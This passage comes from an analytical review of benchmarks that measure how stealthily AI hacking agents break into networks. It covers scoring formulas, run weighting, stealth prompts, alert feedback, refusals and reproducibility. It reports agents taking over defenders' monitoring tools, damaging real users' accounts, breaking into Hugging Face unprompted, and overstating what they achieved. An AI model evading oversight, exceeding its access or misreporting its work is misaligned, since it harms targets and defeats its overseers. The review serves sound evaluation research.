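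In the callback-listener task, the agent has to register an address that will receive a message from the target, and it fails if it uses a lasting address that could identify whoever is behind the attack. This is a matter of operational security, but it affects attribution more than detection. Agents solved the task in 38 of 54 runs, but none of those solutions was clean.

About half of the benchmark's reckless solutions (94 of 189) come from three tasks about damage or attribution: callback-listener, the user-account task, and another in which agents interfered with real users' accounts.

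Dawson and Wood describe the stealthy and reckless routes for ten of the 14 tasks. In only two of these, the difference depends mainly on the number or pattern of requests, which is what monitoring software would react to. Agents solved one of the two in 9 of 42 runs and the other in 3 of 44. All 12 solutions were reckless, and they are far too few to show which models are better at avoiding detection. The 30-second limit on commands may also have distorted these results, because some rate limits required a wait of 60 seconds. The stealthy route didn't involve waiting, but an agent that had been blocked after a mistake couldn't easily wait for the block to end.

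All 64 runs of the task about keeping a key out of an uploaded file were clean, so the mistake that an agent had made on a real company's system never recurred. Because every model passed, this task doesn't help distinguish careful models from careless ones, and neither do the four tasks that no model ever solved cleanly.

### The uneven spread of runs

The models had between 69 and 119 runs each. Dawson and Wood argue that this difference introduces no bias, because each score is a share of the model's own runs. That would be true if every model's runs were spread evenly over the tasks, but Kimi K3, for example, had ten runs on some tasks and only one on another.

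A model's published score is

published score = sum of (nₜ/N) × pₜ over all tasks,

where N is the model's total number of runs, nₜ its number of runs on task t, and pₜ the share of those that were clean successes. A task with ten runs therefore counts twice as much as one with five. Giving each of the 14 tasks equal weight means replacing nₜ/N with 1/14.

Claude Opus 4.8's published score is 53.8 per cent, or 63 clean successes in 117 runs, but it would be 45 per cent if each task counted equally. The model had ten runs on each of the seven tasks that it sometimes solved cleanly, and 63 of those 70 runs (90 per cent) were clean successes. It had only 47 runs on the seven tasks that it never solved cleanly, so those tasks count for less in the published score.

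The same calculation for the other models, using the paper's table of results by task, gives:

| Model | Runs | Reckless (%) | Clean, as published (%) | Clean, equal task weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 27.4 | 53.8 | 45.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 39.4 | 52.5 | 43.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 36.1 | 50.4 | 42.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 24.1 | 41.1 | 34.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 7.1 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
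| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 115 | 6.1 | 34.8 | 29.5 |

Unequal run counts therefore do affect the scores, contrary to the claim that they don't. Nemotron and DeepSeek had exactly five runs per task, so their scores stay the same, while the five models with about 100 runs or more lose 5 to 9 points. Opus's lead over Nemotron shrinks from 14 points to 5, and Qwen drops from fourth place to sixth. The extra runs were disproportionately on tasks that the models solved cleanly, possibly because attempts at difficult tasks take more steps and so run into more hosting errors.

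Run counts also affected the paper's comparison of ability. The paper names GLM 5.2 as the model that solved the most because GLM had 103 successes. But GLM had 119 runs, so its success rate was 87 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for Kimi K3.

Equal weights also have a drawback, because a single run can matter a lot. Kimi K3 had three runs on one task and succeeded cleanly in one of them. Had that run failed, the model's equal-weight score would have been 41.3 per cent instead of 43.7, so the order of the top three models is still in doubt. The paper's main finding, that no model succeeded cleanly in more than 54 per cent of runs, holds with either weighting. An evaluator might have good reason to give some tasks more weight, for instance because they are more common in real attacks, but hosting errors shouldn't decide the weights.

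## How should success and stealth be combined in one score?

StealthBench's main score is the share of runs in which a model obtains the flag cleanly. An evaluator could merge success and stealth in other ways, and the choice can change which agent looks more dangerous. Suppose an evaluator knows whether each of N runs reached the objective, and whether the defender detected the agent before it got there (or, if it never got there, before the run ended). Every run then belongs in one of four groups:

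| | No detection first | Detection first |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the objective | s | r |
| Never reached it | q | d |

Four composite scores follow from these counts and from the times of the events.

| Composite | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected success rate | U = s / N | If somebody launches the agent once, how likely is it to finish unnoticed? |
| Undetected share of successes | s / (s + r) | If the agent has succeeded, how likely is it that nobody noticed? |
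| Penalised success | P = (s + r − c(r + d)) / N | What is an average run worth to an attacker who loses c whenever a defender notices? |
| Undetected success by time t | U(t) = sum of (sⱼ/nⱼ) × S(tⱼ₋₁) over all success times tⱼ up to t | How likely is the agent to finish unnoticed within t hours? |

The last formula is the cumulative incidence used above for detection times. Here detection is a competing event, sⱼ is the number of undetected successes at time tⱼ, and nⱼ and S mean the same as before.

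The undetected success rate equals the overall success rate multiplied by the share of successes that went undetected. When c = 0, penalised success equals the overall success rate. If every run continues until it succeeds, fails or is detected, U(t) ends at U.

The time curve U(t) also accounts for how quickly an agent succeeds. Suppose agent G finishes unnoticed in 4 of 10 runs, always within an hour, while agent H does so in 5 of 10 runs but needs six hours each time. H has the higher undetected success rate, but after two hours U(t) is 40 per cent for G and zero for H. On a network where a stolen login expires after four hours, only G would finish in time.

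### A weak agent can look careful

StealthBench has no defender, so its judges' "clean" verdict has to stand in for "undetected" here. It is also stricter in one respect, because the judges consider what an agent does after obtaining the flag. Two of the models swap places depending on the denominator:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Trinity Large Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 117 | 115 |
| Successes | 95 | 47 |
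| Clean successes | 63 | 40 |
| Reckless successes | 32 | 7 |
| Clean share of all runs | 54% | 35% |
| Clean share of successes | 66% | 85% |

Counting only successes leaves out 68 of Trinity's runs but only 22 of Opus's. Most of Trinity's remaining runs come from easy tasks. The four tasks with the highest clean success rates across all eight models account for 33 of Trinity's 40 clean successes. Trinity did worse than Opus even on those four tasks, succeeding cleanly in 33 of 40 runs while Opus did so in all 40.

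Reckless actions were more tempting on the other ten tasks. Opus obtained the flag in 55 of its 77 runs on them, and 32 of those successes were reckless. Trinity obtained it in at most 14 of 75 runs. An agent that seldom gets far enough to delete a user account or flood a login page has few chances to be reckless, and the conditional share excludes its failed runs.

Selection may not explain the whole difference. On the ten harder tasks, at least half of Trinity's successes were clean, compared with 42 per cent of Opus's. But Trinity had at most 14 successes on those tasks, and six of its seven clean ones came from two tasks. On those two, Opus succeeded cleanly in 13 of 20 runs and Trinity in 6 of 17.

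Dawson and Wood also publish "Stealth@Solve", the judges' average stealth score over successful runs. It has the same problem of ignoring failures. Trinity scores highest at 0.84, while Opus scores 0.66. Dawson and Wood call Trinity the stealthiest model and suggest that some models avoid reckless actions partly by avoiding difficult ones. But the counts would be the same if Trinity had tried the difficult tasks and failed. A fairer test of carefulness would compare the two models only on tasks that both solve often.

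The conditional share is still useful for measuring what fraction of successful break-ins goes unnoticed, but not for ranking agents.

### How much should a detection cost?

Penalised success requires a value for c. StealthBench's published results don't show how many failed runs were also careless, so only reckless successes can carry a penalty here. Each one earns a point for the success and loses c, for a net loss of k = c − 1. Opus and Trinity tie when

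63/117 − k × 32/117 = 40/115 − k × 7/115,

which gives k = 0.897. If each reckless success cancels out about 0.9 of a clean one, the two models have equal scores. With a smaller penalty Opus leads, and with a larger one Trinity does.

Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 28 clean and 5 reckless successes in 70 runs, overtakes Opus even sooner, at k = 0.69. The table shows the net score per 100 runs.

| Net loss per reckless success (k) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Trinity Large Thinking |
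|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8 | 40.0 | 34.8 |
| 0.5 | 40.2 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| 1 | 26.5 | 32.9 | 28.7 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 25.7 | 22.6 |

The uneven spread of runs over tasks favours Opus, so both tie points would probably be lower if every task counted equally.

One way to choose k is to ask how often an attacker could tolerate being caught. If a share p of an agent's successes is clean, the average success is worth p − (1 − p)k, which is zero when p = k/(1 + k). A k of 0.9 therefore fits an attacker who breaks even when 47 per cent of successes are clean. No single penalty is correct, because the choice depends on the kind of attacker the evaluator has in mind. Someone attacking thousands of small firms with disposable accounts might accept a far lower share of clean successes, and a spy with one irreplaceable foothold would demand a higher one.

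A large penalty also rewards inaction. An agent that refuses to start scores zero, so when k is 2, Claude Opus 5, which refused StealthBench's tasks, would outrank Opus 4.8, which scores −0.9. Refusing is good behaviour, but it isn't evidence of stealth. Publishing the penalty values at which agents tie, as with severity weights for alerts, lets readers apply their own penalty.

### What happens when a benchmark charges for detection

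Most benchmarks still don't penalize agents for triggering alerts, and AISI's ranges had no such penalty as of July 2026. *CyScenarioBench*, a private benchmark from the AI testing firm Irregular, includes monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, but its listed metrics cover planning errors such as wrong turns and dead ends.

The benchmark in *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is an exception. It has an attacker, a defender and a judge, all running on Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker starts with access to a small Windows network and acts in rounds. After each round, the defender reads the machines' activity logs and decides whether there is an intrusion. The judge compares the defender's evidence with what the attacker did and scores that evidence from 0 to 100. If the score is 75 or more, the attacker loses everything it gained in that round, and the judge adds the blocked actions to a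 forbidden list. The run then continues, up to a limit of 8 to 12 rounds.

Zheng and Zhu tested four attack systems in five scenarios at three defence levels, running each combination 20 times. The weak defender has noisy logs and no detection rules. The medium one has clean logs and four rules, and the strong one also has information about the attacker's usual methods. The table shows how many of each system's 100 runs succeeded at each defence level.

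| Attack system | Weak defender | Medium defender | Strong defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT's own attacker | 94 | 77 | 52 |
| Claude Code | 94 | 63 | 37 |
| PentestGPT | 70 | 41 | 12 |
| Aurora | 84 | 20 | 0 |

Aurora, which writes its whole attack script in advance, beats PentestGPT against the weak defender but falls far behind against the medium one. A test without a capable defender would have ranked them in the wrong order for most purposes.

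These figures include successes by attackers that were detected, since an attacker caught in round two can still succeed in round five. Against the medium defender, ZERO-APT's attacker and Claude Code were detected at almost the same rate, 31 and about 32 per cent, but Claude Code's success rate was 14 points lower. That gap probably reflects differences in recovering from setbacks and issuing commands that work more than differences in stealth. The success rates under defence, read alone, could wrongly suggest that Claude Code was noisier.

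The rules also help both sides in unrealistic ways. The judge tells the attacker which evidence gave it away, so the attacker can avoid repeating the mistake, but a real intruder may never find out. The medium and strong defenders benefit because the logs they search lack the background activity of a working company.

In one of the five scenarios, covert data theft, a single detection compromises the mission. Against the strong defender, ZERO-APT's attacker succeeded in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario, compared with 8 and 6 in two scenarios that allow recovery after detection. The scenarios also differ in other ways, so isolating the effect of the stricter rule would require running the same scenario under both rules.

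### Credit for progress before detection

The undetected success rate gives no credit to an agent that a defender catches one step from the end. Many benchmarks without defenders already award partial credit, as AISI does for the steps completed on its range. ExploitBench, which tests attacks on software flaws in the Chromium browser, grades agents on a scale from reaching the vulnerable code to running arbitrary code, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

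Adding detection to such a score is simple:

M = steps completed before detection / all steps.

If the defender catches an agent after step 20 of 30, the agent scores 0.67 and earns nothing for later steps. An agent that gets stuck at step 15 without anyone noticing scores 0.5. This ranking is debatable, because the stuck agent still has a foothold that its operator could use later, while the caught agent may have lost all access.

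An average of M can also hide how often an agent completes every step undetected, which is the outcome that matters most. Suppose the defender catches agent J after step 20 in every run. It catches agent K after step 10 in half the runs, and K completes all 30 steps undetected in the other half. Both average 0.67, but J never succeeds and K succeeds half the time. Plotting the share of runs that complete each step undetected shows this difference. J's curve stays at 100 per cent up to step 20 and then drops to zero, while K's drops to 50 per cent after step 10 and stays there. The average height of each curve is the agent's mean M, so readers can still calculate the mean if the evaluator publishes only the curve.

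Giving every step equal credit is another weakness. A defender who catches the agent at step 20 can reset the passwords it stole at step 12, but can't retrieve the files it copied at step 18. An evaluator could mark in advance which steps a defender can reverse, and report the irreversible ones separately. Even then, M depends on the defender's speed, because an agent keeps earning credit while the alert it triggered is still in the queue.

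### Should the run stop at detection?

Stopping a run at the first detection saves computing time and gives the undetected success rate directly. But it treats detection as the end of the attack, so evaluators can't see whether the agent would have noticed the defender, changed its methods or done damage while leaving.

Stopping runs at detection can greatly reduce the number counted as successes. In the enterprise runs in *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone and colleagues let each run continue against an active defender and counted all ten as compromises, including the seven with a detection. If they had stopped each run at detection, as few as three might have counted as successes.

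Continuing the run after a detection overstates success if the defender only watches. An agent that then takes over ten machines has shown only that it can do so when the defender doesn't respond. Stopping at detection assumes a perfect response and continuing without interference assumes none, so the two results give lower and upper estimates of success against a defender who responds. The upper estimate can be too low if the response backfires, for example when defenders lock themselves out of their own network.

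The gap between the two estimates depends on how much an active defender achieves, and the published summaries differ on that. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that attackers succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time on undefended ranges, and that defender agents reduced this *to* between 0 and 55 per cent. Balassone and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, describe the earlier result as a reduction *by* 0 to 55 per cent, which could mean that defenders sometimes made no difference.

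Continuing a run after detection is more useful than stopping it, provided the evaluator records when detection occurred. Stopping the run permanently loses the data on what would have followed, while the undetected success rate can still be calculated from a full run by ignoring everything after detection. Running some attempts against an active defender and others against a passive one would show how much the outcome depends on the defender's response.

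An evaluator who stops runs on detection should first check that the agent's activity caused the alarm. The weak defender in ZERO-APT had a false-positive rate of 48 per cent, so ending a run at every alarm would have penalised attackers for the defender's mistakes.

### One number or several?

A single score is easier to use in a decision. A developer can set a limit in advance, such as requiring extra safeguards for any model with an undetected success rate above 20 per cent, and compare successive models against it. If several scores are published and none is named as the main one, each developer can quote whichever flatters its model most. Trinity's maker could advertise 85 per cent and Opus's maker 54 per cent, and both would be accurate. Of the four composites, the undetected success rate is the best candidate for a main score because it is easy to interpret as a probability and needs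 no penalty weight.

The clean success rate can, however, be similar for agents that would need to improve in different ways. GLM 5.2 succeeded in 87 per cent of its StealthBench runs, and 50 per cent of its runs were clean successes. Nemotron succeeded in 47 per cent, and 40 per cent were clean successes. The models are ten points apart on clean success, but GLM could gain up to 36 points by becoming more careful with tasks it already solves. Nemotron could gain only 7 points that way, and any further gain would require it to become more capable. Anyone forecasting what the next version of a model might do needs to know whether it would have to become more careful or more capable to improve.

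Composite formulas can also make stealth almost disappear. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system for rating how difficult a test scenario is, with operational security as one of six capabilities. If a step requires two capabilities with difficulties a and b, its score is

ln(eᵃ + eᵇ − 1).

In SOLVE+, a step's score depends mostly on the harder capability it requires. A step that scores 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2 overall, so the need to stay hidden adds only 0.2. In Irregular's worked example, a re-enactment of an APT29 attack, one data-collection step gets most of its score of 0.8 from operational security, but a reader can't tell this from the scenario's total of 5.4. Irregular therefore publishes the score for each step beside the total. SOLVE+ rates scenarios, not agents, but an agent score built the same way would have the same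 defect.

Cost is another reason to report the components alongside the combined score. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) argue in *Beyond Success Rate* that tests of peak ability under generous budgets are incomplete because every reasoning step and tool call costs something. On StealthBench, a clean success cost $0.54 with GLM and $1.08 with Opus. An attacker with many targets might prefer GLM at half the price, despite its lower clean success rate, unless its reckless runs led to arrests or lost equipment. The dollar figures don't include either.

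The most useful report would give the undetected success rate as the main score, along with the four counts s, r, q and d, and the curve U(t) where times are available. Readers could then calculate the conditional share, apply their own penalty and see whether an agent failed quietly or noisily. StealthBench's published results combine q and d, so readers can't tell from them whether Opus's 22 failed runs and Trinity's 68 were careful or careless. Other researchers could separate the two counts using the public verdicts on individual runs.

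## Do AI agents hide when nobody tells them to, and does telling them help?

An agent's default behaviour is what it does under a neutral prompt, which sets a goal but doesn't mention stealth. Its capability is what it can do when somebody asks it to be quiet and gives it suitable tools. StealthBench tested default behaviour, and no model obtained the flag cleanly in more than 54 per cent of its runs. This doesn't show how quiet those models could be if asked.

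An agent's default is its undetected success rate, U, with a neutral prompt and standard tools. Its capability is the highest U it could reach with any prompt and tools available to an attacker. Apart from chance variation, every test therefore gives a lower bound on capability. An agent that finishes unnoticed in 10 per cent of neutral runs might do so in 90 per cent with better instructions. Testing with a stealth prompt may raise the lower bound, but it can't give an upper bound, because a better prompt or tool may exist.

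An agent that stays quiet when told to won't necessarily do so by default either. Staying quiet usually takes longer, and an agent may not do it without a reason. In deliberate attacks, how well the agent can hide matters most, because the attacker can tell it to hide. Its default behavior matters when it breaks into something that nobody told it to attack, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

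Default behaviour also varies by task. With the same neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 solved StealthBench's password-reset task cleanly in all ten runs and the user-account task cleanly in none of eight. The neutral prompt, which Dawson and Wood publish in full, still describes the model as "an autonomous security testing agent". Testers who have the owner's permission often don't need to hide, so some of the careless behaviour may be a reasonable reading of the instructions. Dawson and Wood suggest another cause, that training rewards models for a working exploit without penalising the traces it leaves, but they present this as a hypothesis that their benchmark can't test.

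### Agents with instructions to be stealthy

The eight models in the benchmark never received an instruction to avoid these mistakes, so their results don't test Dawson and Wood's introductory claim that agents make them "even when explicitly instructed otherwise". The claim may be true of the incidents behind the benchmark.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, to work slowly, leave few traces and blend in with normal traffic. In one run it still made 6,192 attempts to guess passwords. On the military range, it attempted evasion only to regain access after the defender had noticed and blocked it, and it spent about six hours trying to get around the block. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that their tests probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a real attacker, and they leave open whether prompting alone can produce realistic evasion.

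Balassone and colleagues used the same attacker model on the same two ranges, but with profiles of five hacking groups, some of them known for stealth. The table compares the two studies' detection times in minutes.

| Range and defender | General stealth prompt | Five group profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, Opus 4.6 | about 120 | 21, 30, 49, 121, never |
| Enterprise, alias2-mini | about 20 | 8, 35, 120, never, never |
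| Military, Opus 4.6 | 32 | 10, 14, 23, 35, 90 |
| Military, alias2-mini | never | 16, never, three runs with no time |

In all four rows, the result with the general stealth prompt falls within the range of results with the profiles, so there is no sign that one kind of prompt made the agent quieter than the other. But the comparison is weak because the general prompt has one run per row, the sessions differed in length, and the second study used a later version of the software around the model. Neither study included a neutral prompt, so the two kinds of prompt might have helped equally or not at all.

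Balassone and colleagues report that no agent used traditional evasion techniques, but their own list of observed techniques labels at least three of the enterprise runs with ATT&CK techniques for tampering with security tools or obscuring commands. "Little evasion" would be a safer description than "none". The experiment tested agents that were asked to act in the style of a stealthy group but had standard penetration-testing tools rather than the group's own. Balassone and colleagues leave stealth-focused prompts and specialised evasion tools to future work.

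None of these intrusion studies ran the same agent on the same range with and without a stealth instruction, though developers or their outside testers may have done so privately. The nearest controlled evidence concerns one part of operational security, hiding the model's identity. Pasquini and colleagues separately tested agents told to report a false model name. As described earlier, the false names did little to prevent identification. The defender in that study could see only the requests and commands that reached its decoy. An agent can therefore follow an instruction to conceal something and still reveal it in other ways, so evaluators should measure whether the concealment worked as well as whether the agent followed the instruction.

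### Who supplies the stealth?

A model's operators can supply some of the stealth. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* discusses the 2025 campaign that attackers ran with Claude Code. The operators built software around the model so that its activity would look like ordinary security work to both Anthropic and the target. The model regularly overstated its achievements, even claiming access it didn't have, and people had to check its results.

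Testing the model alone could miss this kind of concealment, so Irregular wants evaluators to test the model together with its tools and the surrounding software. They would measure what the whole system can achieve, how its actions appear in the AI provider's records, and which changes to the model or service alter the outcome. Organisations that run critical systems would also check how visible the same attack is in their own logs. The article describes this programme but includes no tasks or scores.

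An evaluator could also test evasion through short exercises in which the whole task is to get past a detector. These would measure capability under instruction with less effort than full intrusions, and failures would be easier to diagnose. But they would not measure whether agents hide by default, since the task itself tells the agent to evade, or how well agents stay quiet while pursuing another goal. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of passing unnoticed at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting through 30 steps unnoticed is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. An agent can therefore score well on single exercises and still have a low rate of undetected success in full intrusions, although a defender that checks only a few of the steps would catch it less often.

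### Does it help to show an agent its alerts?

If agents are noisy because they don't know what a defender can see, telling them which actions raised alerts should help. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026) gives a discouraging example from another field, in which a language model played a dishonest member of a team of robots. The prompt gave it the alarm threshold, the number of alarms it was allowed and, in every round, the number it had already caused. The model found roughly the right form of attack, but it caused about ten alarms whatever its limit, even when the limit was one or less. The software didn't enforce the limit, though an attacker could presumably add a program that did.

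The intrusion benchmark by Zheng and Zhu also provides feedback, but the amount depends on the attack system. The attacker they built receives the judge's full ruling, including the evidence that exposed it or, if it escaped detection, the defender's blind spots. Claude Code is told only whether the round succeeded. The medium defender detected both at almost the same rate, so the detailed rulings may have done little to reduce detection. However, the two systems also plan their attacks differently, which could hide an effect.

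Zheng and Zhu also ran a version of their attacker without the judge's feedback and with its three planning layers merged into one. The success rate fell from 79 to 42 per cent, and the average run lengthened from 4.0 to 6.2 rounds. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the drop came from losing the feedback.

Agents can also get feedback the evaluator didn't mean to give them. In three of four experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker took over monitoring tools. In one of Balassone and colleagues' runs, the agent searched more than 48,000 of the defender's alerts for usernames, and could just as easily have looked for alerts about itself. A test "without feedback" has to keep the alert system out of the agent's reach or record when the agent gets in.

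### An experiment that could answer the question

A sound experiment would vary the prompt and the feedback separately and keep everything else the same, including the model, tools, scenarios, detection stack and time limit. The evaluator would restore the range before every run, randomise the order of the runs and keep the defenders from learning which prompt the agent received. Two prompts and two feedback settings make four conditions. The table shows invented results for 100 runs of each condition.

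| | Neutral, no alerts shown | Stealth, no alerts shown | Neutral, alerts shown | Stealth, alerts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 70 | 55 | 68 | 50 |
| Undetected successes | 14 | 22 | 17 | 35 |
| Median hours to success | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Without feedback, the stealth prompt raises the undetected success rate by 8 percentage points, from 14% to 22%. With feedback, which lets the agent see its alerts, the prompt raises the rate by 18 points, from 17% to 35%. The 10-point difference, called the interaction, estimates how much more the prompt helps when the agent has feedback.

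Without feedback, the prompt doubles the share of successes that go undetected, from 20 to 40 per cent, but the agent succeeds in 15 fewer runs and takes an hour longer. If the evaluator stopped every run after two and a half hours, many of the stealthy successes would count as failures and the prompt might seem useless. The evaluator should therefore set a time limit long enough for a slow agent to finish, and report the times separately.

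Even with 100 runs per condition, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 8-point gain would be about −3 to +19 points, so the prompt might have had no effect. The evaluator would need about 360 runs per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a true difference between rates of 14 and 22 per cent. Zheng and Zhu ran each combination of system, scenario and defender 20 times, and Balassone and colleagues ran each of theirs once. The larger gain of 18 points, with an interval of about 6 to 30, would be easier to confirm.

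A stealth prompt asks the agent to avoid detection and also hints that somebody may be watching. A third prompt, which says that the network is monitored but gives no instruction about it, would separate these effects. If agents became quieter just from knowing about the defender, the neutral prompt would understate how quietly they behave on a network where they can see security software.

The wording of the stealth prompt matters too, and one failed prompt doesn't prove that the agent can't hide. Evaluators should try several prompts and tools on practice scenarios, then test the best combination on new scenarios. Choosing and scoring a combination on the same runs would exaggerate capability. If ten prompts all had a true success rate of 20 per cent and the evaluator ran each 20 times, the best of the ten would score about 34 per cent on average, by luck alone. Reporting the effort spent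 on finding the prompt also helps readers judge whether a determined attacker could do better.

Repeating StealthBench with a prompt that asks for stealth would be a cheap first test. The original 771 runs and their judging cost $345, and a repeat should cost about the same. The result would show whether judges considered the agents more careful, but not whether defenders would fail to detect them. The judges currently see the agent's task instruction, and asking for stealth there might change how strictly they grade. Hiding the instruction from the judges would only partly solve this problem, because the agent may mention it in its reasoning.

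### Refusals and other confounds

A request to avoid detection may sound more malicious than a request to test a website, so a stealth prompt could lead to more refusals. Suppose an agent given a neutral prompt never refuses and succeeds undetected in 20 of 100 runs. Given a stealth prompt, it refuses 40 of 100 runs and succeeds undetected in 18 of the other 60. Its undetected success rate falls from 20 to 18 per cent if refusals count as failures, but rises to 30 per cent if they are excluded. The first calculation describes the model as the public would encounter it. The second is closer to what an attacker might achieve by overcoming the refusals, but it may be too high if the agent mostly refused the harder scenarios. An evaluator should publish both figures and the number of refusals.

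A refusal may come from a content filter rather than the model. When Dawson and Wood first tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an outside service, a filter intermittently blocked the prompt, and the agent took no action in 50 of 70 runs. They later obtained 69 usable runs through OpenAI's access programme for security work. Scoring the blocked runs on alerts alone would have made the agent look very stealthy, because an agent that does nothing triggers no alerts. Dawson and Wood didn't try to overcome refusals, so their results cover only models that complied. To measure capability, a developer could test a version of the model without its refusal training.

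Safety training can also affect stealth scores in less obvious ways. A model might accept the task but put little effort into hiding, which would look like a lack of skill. It might also avoid damaging other people's accounts for ethical reasons, which would improve its stealth score. Comparing versions of the same model with and without the training would help separate these effects from ability.

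The software around the model can make an agent noisy regardless of its instructions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that in sessions of more than eight hours, their software had to summarise the agent's history to fit the model's memory. The summaries lost passwords and scan results, so the agent scanned the same machines again. Saving findings to files reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A stealth prompt that slows an agent down makes such losses more likely, so it could lead to more scans even though the agent is trying to make fewer. Other limits, such as StealthBench's cap of 50 turns, can also penalise a patient agent, so evaluators should check whether the prompt's effect holds with more memory and looser limits.

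### If the agent suspects a test

An agent that believes it is in an exercise may behave differently from one that believes the network is real. It might be reckless because it assumes the users are fictional, or careful because it expects somebody to read its trace. StealthBench makes the exercise easy to recognise because the prompt asks for a "flag" and gives its format. The published default may therefore reflect how agents behave in exercises rather than on real networks. The incidents behind the benchmark show that agents also make such mistakes on real companies' systems, but they don't show how often.

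An instruction to be stealthy could also make the agent more suspicious that it is being tested, so a difference in behaviour between prompts may come from the suspicion and not from the instruction itself. Searching the trace for remarks about a test would help, but an agent may not state its suspicions, and some models show only a summary of their reasoning.

A better check is to run both prompts in two versions of each scenario. One version would keep the obvious signs of an exercise, while the other would replace the flag with an ordinary business file and use realistic machine names and user activity. If the stealth prompt has the same effect in both versions, these signs probably don't explain the effect. The agent's suspicion of being tested can't be ruled out altogether, because it may recognise even the more realistic version as a test.

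## Would the same agent get the same score again?

The same agent can get a different stealth score on a repeated test because of differences in the choices it happens to make, the scenario, the detection product, the product's rules and settings, what the product has retained from earlier runs, or the person or model that reads the alerts. Unless evaluators know how much each of these affects the score, they can't tell whether an agent with a better score is stealthier or was just lucky.

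### The agent's own randomness

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different attacks. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Galip Erdem ran four models 100 times each against a machine with three weakly protected services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and the small open model qwen2.5-coder in 25. GPT-4o-mini went through 98 different sequences of attack stages in its 100 runs, and Gemini went through 48. The study didn't measure detection, but an agent that takes a new route each time will probably encounter different detection rules.

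Earlier studies typically ran each model 1 to 10 times. If a model's true success rate is 56 per cent, three runs will all succeed or all fail about a quarter of the time, and the evaluator may conclude that the model is perfectly consistent.

Erdem's models are old, but newer agents vary too. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested whether five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could find weaknesses in mobile apps. Each agent tried 50 configurations twice. Of the 250 pairings of agent and configuration, 77 produced at least one success and 47 produced two. When an attempt succeeded, the same agent's other attempt at that configuration also succeeded 76 per cent of the time. The variation may be concentrated in some scenarios. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) repeated 15 reconstructed incidents 30 times each with one model. The outcome varied in six incidents and was the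 same every time in the other nine.

Some differences between runs have causes outside the model. In Erdem's study, a capacity failure at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. One of the attack tools also saved its results between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs started with part of the work already done. Erdem estimates that this shortened each run by up to 30 seconds. On a monitored network, it would probably also have reduced the number of requests a defender could notice.

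### Different products, different gaps

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) compared the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as of October 2022. Each product had rules for 48 to 55 per cent of ATT&CK's techniques. Splunk and Elastic rate their rules by risk, and each had high-risk rules for only about a quarter of the techniques. Fifty-three of the 191 techniques had no rule in any of the three products.

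The products differed in which techniques they had rules for. ATT&CK's Discovery tactic, which covers looking around a network, had 30 techniques at the time. All three products had rules for 8 of them, and at least one product did for 24. For the 16 covered by only one or two products, whether an intruder faced a rule depended on which product the defender had bought. The products also labelled the same threats with different techniques, so "caught at technique X" can mean different things in two reports. Virkud and colleagues didn't run any attacks, and a rule for a technique doesn't necessarily catch every way of using it.

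The public Sigma collection had rules for 79 per cent of the techniques in 2022, more than any of the commercial products. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) found that the collection still relied on a single rule for a quarter of the techniques it covered. Commercial products have since added automatic detection that doesn't appear in any published rule list, so rule coverage shows less about what they detect than it did in 2022.

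*An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Karantzas and Patsakis, 2021) describes running attacks against eleven EDR products, though its results also include other products and some updated versions. More than half of the 112 attacks succeeded, and most of the successful ones raised no alert. Three of four attacks succeeded against the original version of one product, but none did against a later version. Another product took five hours to detect an attack in one trial and 25 minutes to detect the same attack in another.

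Those results are weak evidence about today's products, but outcomes still change over time. *BypassGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents against six current endpoint products, repeated 71 successful tests one to four weeks later and got the same outcome in 62.

Two detection systems in the same organisation can give opposite results. In the AISI test described earlier, the basic alerting product missed the autonomous agent entirely, while a more advanced system, which combined scans of the cloud environment with the sensor on the machines, detected it. AISI says only that this system caught "some of the aggressive behaviour". The agents' most notable attack chained five steps to reach other users' data, and AISI doesn't say whether it triggered any of the alerts. AISI also doesn't name either product or give the number of runs, so nobody could repeat the comparison from the published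 account.

### When earlier runs affect later ones

The best evidence on how a product changes during a test comes from Prinos and Brush's 20 attacks, whose alert counts appeared earlier. They ran the attacks to compare AI agents that choose a defender's security settings. Their lab had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine, spread over two separately managed networks that trusted each other. The attacker was NodeZero, Horizon3.ai's automated penetration tester. The defending product was Microsoft Defender XDR, which has rules that customers can switch on and an automatic layer that can cut off user accounts or isolate machines.

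The 20 attacks took place over nine days. Four were baseline tests, and the other 16 followed settings changes chosen by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or by a small security model from Cisco. Each attack took one to two hours.

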